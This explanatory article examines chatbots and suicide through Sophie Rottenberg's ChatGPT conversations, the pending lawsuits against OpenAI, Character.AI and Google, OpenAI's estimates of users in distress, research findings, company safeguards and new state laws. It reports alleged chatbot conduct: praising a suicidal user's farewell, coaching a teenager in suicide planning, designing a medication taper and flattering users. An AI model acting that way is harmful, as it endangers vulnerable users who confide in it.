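Sophie Rottenberg was a 29-year-old health policy analyst who had left her job in Washington and spent the summer of 2024 travelling. That autumn she told her parents she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

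Months later, the friend asked to see Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot played a therapist called Harry. Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the log with NPR. In the conversations, Sophie told the chatbot things she had kept from everyone else. It recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it.

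Reiley believes talking to ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She and her husband chose not to sue, so OpenAI has not had to answer her account in court. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT is trained to recognise warning signs, including ones that emerge over time, refuse harmful requests, and encourage people to contact a trusted person, a professional or a crisis line.

Reiley's explanation is plausible. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation with a flattering chatbot made people somewhat more likely to feel they had already talked about a problem enough. But those were ordinary problems. Many suicidal people also hide their thoughts without any chatbot, for example because they fear being sent to hospital or becoming a burden. In an essay for *The New York Times* in August 2025, Reiley wrote that Sophie had told ChatGPT she hadn't confided in anyone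 and didn't plan to. We can't tell from the log whether she would have changed her mind if she hadn't had ChatGPT to write to.

### What a therapist would have had to do

A licensed therapist in the United States who learns that a client may be suicidal must take reasonable care to keep them safe. The details vary by state, but the therapist would normally ask about the client's intentions, past attempts and sources of support, and judge how urgent the danger is. They would then agree on a plan with the client for getting through the next crisis, arrange to see them again soon and keep a record. If the danger is serious, the therapist may break confidentiality to involve relatives or emergency services, and can start the process for compulsory hospital care.

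A chatbot can do some of this, such as asking the right questions and helping to write a safety plan, and in tests leading models ask many of those questions. But it can't see that someone has stopped washing or eating, and it can't check on them in person if they end the chat. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

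Other gaps come from law and product design. A company could employ clinicians to read dangerous conversations and call for help, as some of the therapy trials did. No licensing board supervises ChatGPT or can ban it for misconduct. In California, a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a client seriously threatens. In a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

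The therapist's duties didn't protect Sophie because her therapist never learned what she had told ChatGPT. A rule requiring chatbot companies to alert someone might have helped her, but it could also deter people like her from writing honestly. Some may confide in a chatbot because it won't call their parents. Their chats are less private than they may assume, though. A proposed class action from September 2026 alleges that outside contractors have read millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

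### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others, over the parents' objection and with OpenAI's support. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused the suits until a new judge took over. Not all 12 suits concern deaths. One plaintiff is Allan Brooks, the man who became convinced he had made a great mathematical discovery.

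By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers said the number could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On 1 December, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reported 33 suits. The Raine case does not appear to have reached trial, and the litigation could last for years.

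The first major case concerned a companion chatbot. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Character.AI and Google argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, saying the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. The judge also refused to drop the claim that Google had aided Character.AI's alleged misconduct.

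The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale in October 2026. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company that files, but it doesn't automatically pause those against its co-defendants.

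Parents in North Carolina are also suing Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued Chromebook, drew her into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide. The case moved to a federal court in California in November 2026 (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, mainly arguing that the company made unfounded safety claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These suits may be easier to win than the families', because showing that a company misled customers doesn't generally require proving what caused a particular death.

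In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. They said this amounted to practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

### What a court can and can't establish

The families suing in San Francisco mostly accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product. The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families will probably have to prove that the company was careless. If ChatGPT counts as a product, they could win by showing that its design was defective,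 even if OpenAI took reasonable care.

The plaintiffs have to prove causation either way. In a civil case they must show that it is more likely than not, and in California a cause only has to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole one. A jury could therefore accept that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT and still hold OpenAI responsible. It could also decide that the design was bad but did not contribute to his death.

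Juries decide whether a chatbot caused a person's death by weighing the whole story, which is a reasonable way to settle a dispute but a weak way to measure the chatbot's effect. For example, ChatGPT allegedly answered Zane Shamblin's last messages with a farewell and praise. That is a terrible reply, but it doesn't show what he would have done if ChatGPT had urged him to call someone.

The public could learn more about the companies from the lawsuits. Lawyers can question executives under oath and demand internal documents, such as test results, staff warnings and records of what happened to flagged messages. If OpenAI knew before Adam's death that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, that would bear on whether it acted responsibly. A settlement before trial may keep much of this material private.

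Even a series of verdicts for the families would not show how often chatbots contribute to a death. Lawyers select cases with shocking transcripts, which makes chatbots look more dangerous than they usually are. But many families never look for a transcript. Sophie's parents learned of hers by chance and decided not to sue. There are 33 suits, but the number of people harmed could be higher or lower.

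### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress in their conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

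One person can appear in several rows, so we can't add the rows together. Many of the same people will appear week after week, so we can't multiply the figures by 52 to get a yearly total. OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the suicide estimate since. NPR was still using it in August 2026, when it applied the rate to 900 million users to get 1.35 million people. If the rate has stayed the same, a billion weekly users would mean 1.5 million.

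The percentages are also rough. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 healthy users, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15% of users it flagged. The software will also miss people who hide their intentions or hint at them.

The first two rows count people in crisis, whatever the cause. In a 2023 government survey, about 5% of American adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will hear from many people in crisis. The percentage would be far higher for a telephone helpline than for ChatGPT, but that wouldn't show that helplines make people suicidal. The third row comes closer to measuring a possible effect of the product, but attachment isn't always harmful, and lonely people may be more likely to become attached.

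A rough calculation shows why ChatGPT's effect on suicide rates is hard to detect. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have written to it in their last days. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. National statistics would probably not reveal a change that small, since suicide rates vary by more than that for other reasons.

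### Reports of harm and of help

An August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* covered 119 papers and identified 22 kinds of harm, but found that their rates were still unknown. The list helps people who design tests, since they can check a new model for each harm. Parents and doctors can't use it to judge how worried to be, because it doesn't show whether a harm affects one user in ten or one in ten million.

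Press coverage often goes further than the research. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a *JMIR Mental Health* paper by researchers in London under a headline that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harm. The paper, which draws on existing research, links emotional relationships with chatbots to outcomes including worse symptoms and self-harm, but also mentions possible benefits, such as short-term reductions in loneliness.

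In the 2024 study by Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Their reports deserve to be taken as seriously as the families'. But like the families, the students can't know what would have happened without the chatbot, and some might have called a friend instead.

Comparing surveys with wrongful death suits also can't show whether chatbots save more people than they harm, even with more of both. Surveys can find people a chatbot helped, but they miss anyone whose death it may have contributed to, because they reach only the living. The suits involve only people who died, so they exclude anyone who used a chatbot and survived.

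Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing people who have recently been in a crisis, including those who died, with similar people who haven't. They would need chat logs for both groups, with consent from users or their families, and could check whether particular kinds of reply were more common before a suicide attempt. Differences between the groups could still mislead, because people in crisis write different messages and so get different replies. But the study would include conversations that ended well.

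### What the companies changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory. If the software detects signs of acute distress, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, to apply stricter rules to those who seem under 18. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

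The alerts could have helped a boy whose parents didn't know how much danger he was in. But parents have to set up the link, and those who think of ChatGPT as a homework tool have little reason to. Age estimates don't depend on parents, but they will sometimes be wrong, and checking them may require a photograph or identity document. None of these measures would have applied to Sophie, who was 29.

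OpenAI also changed the model. In October 2025 it reported that, in its own tests, an updated GPT-5 gave what the company considered a good response in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Other researchers have since found that newer versions were not reliably more careful.

One of the newest suits concerns a death that followed all these changes. Charbel Habib's son Mathias, who was 15 and lived in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). According to the suit, as reported by Focal News, Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts in late March, and ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If the account is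 accurate, the new measures failed at least once. This case can't show whether they have prevented other deaths, and nobody seems to have published a study that does.

### What the new laws require

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it treat clients or make decisions about their care. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

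The law applies most clearly to products that companies offer as therapy. A law like this might not have covered Sophie's case, because ChatGPT became a therapist called Harry within her own conversations and OpenAI does not market it as one. The law may also have pushed some people towards less suitable products. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash, the purpose-built support chatbot, saw a message saying that the state had banned such apps but not general-purpose chatbots. Ash's maker has an interest in that argument, but the argument is reasonable. There is little evidence that purpose-built tools are safer, but they are more likely than ChatGPT to have clinicians involved in their design.

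California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, allows the chatbots but requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and suggest a break. People who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for damages. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. That could include general-purpose chatbots, but courts may have to decide.

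A referral rule would have changed little for Adam or Sophie, since ChatGPT had already referred both of them. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made, but the law does not require them to find out whether anyone called the crisis line. This will be the first regular public count of such referrals. A rise could mean that more users are in danger, that the software is better at detecting them, or that it has started referring people who don't need help.
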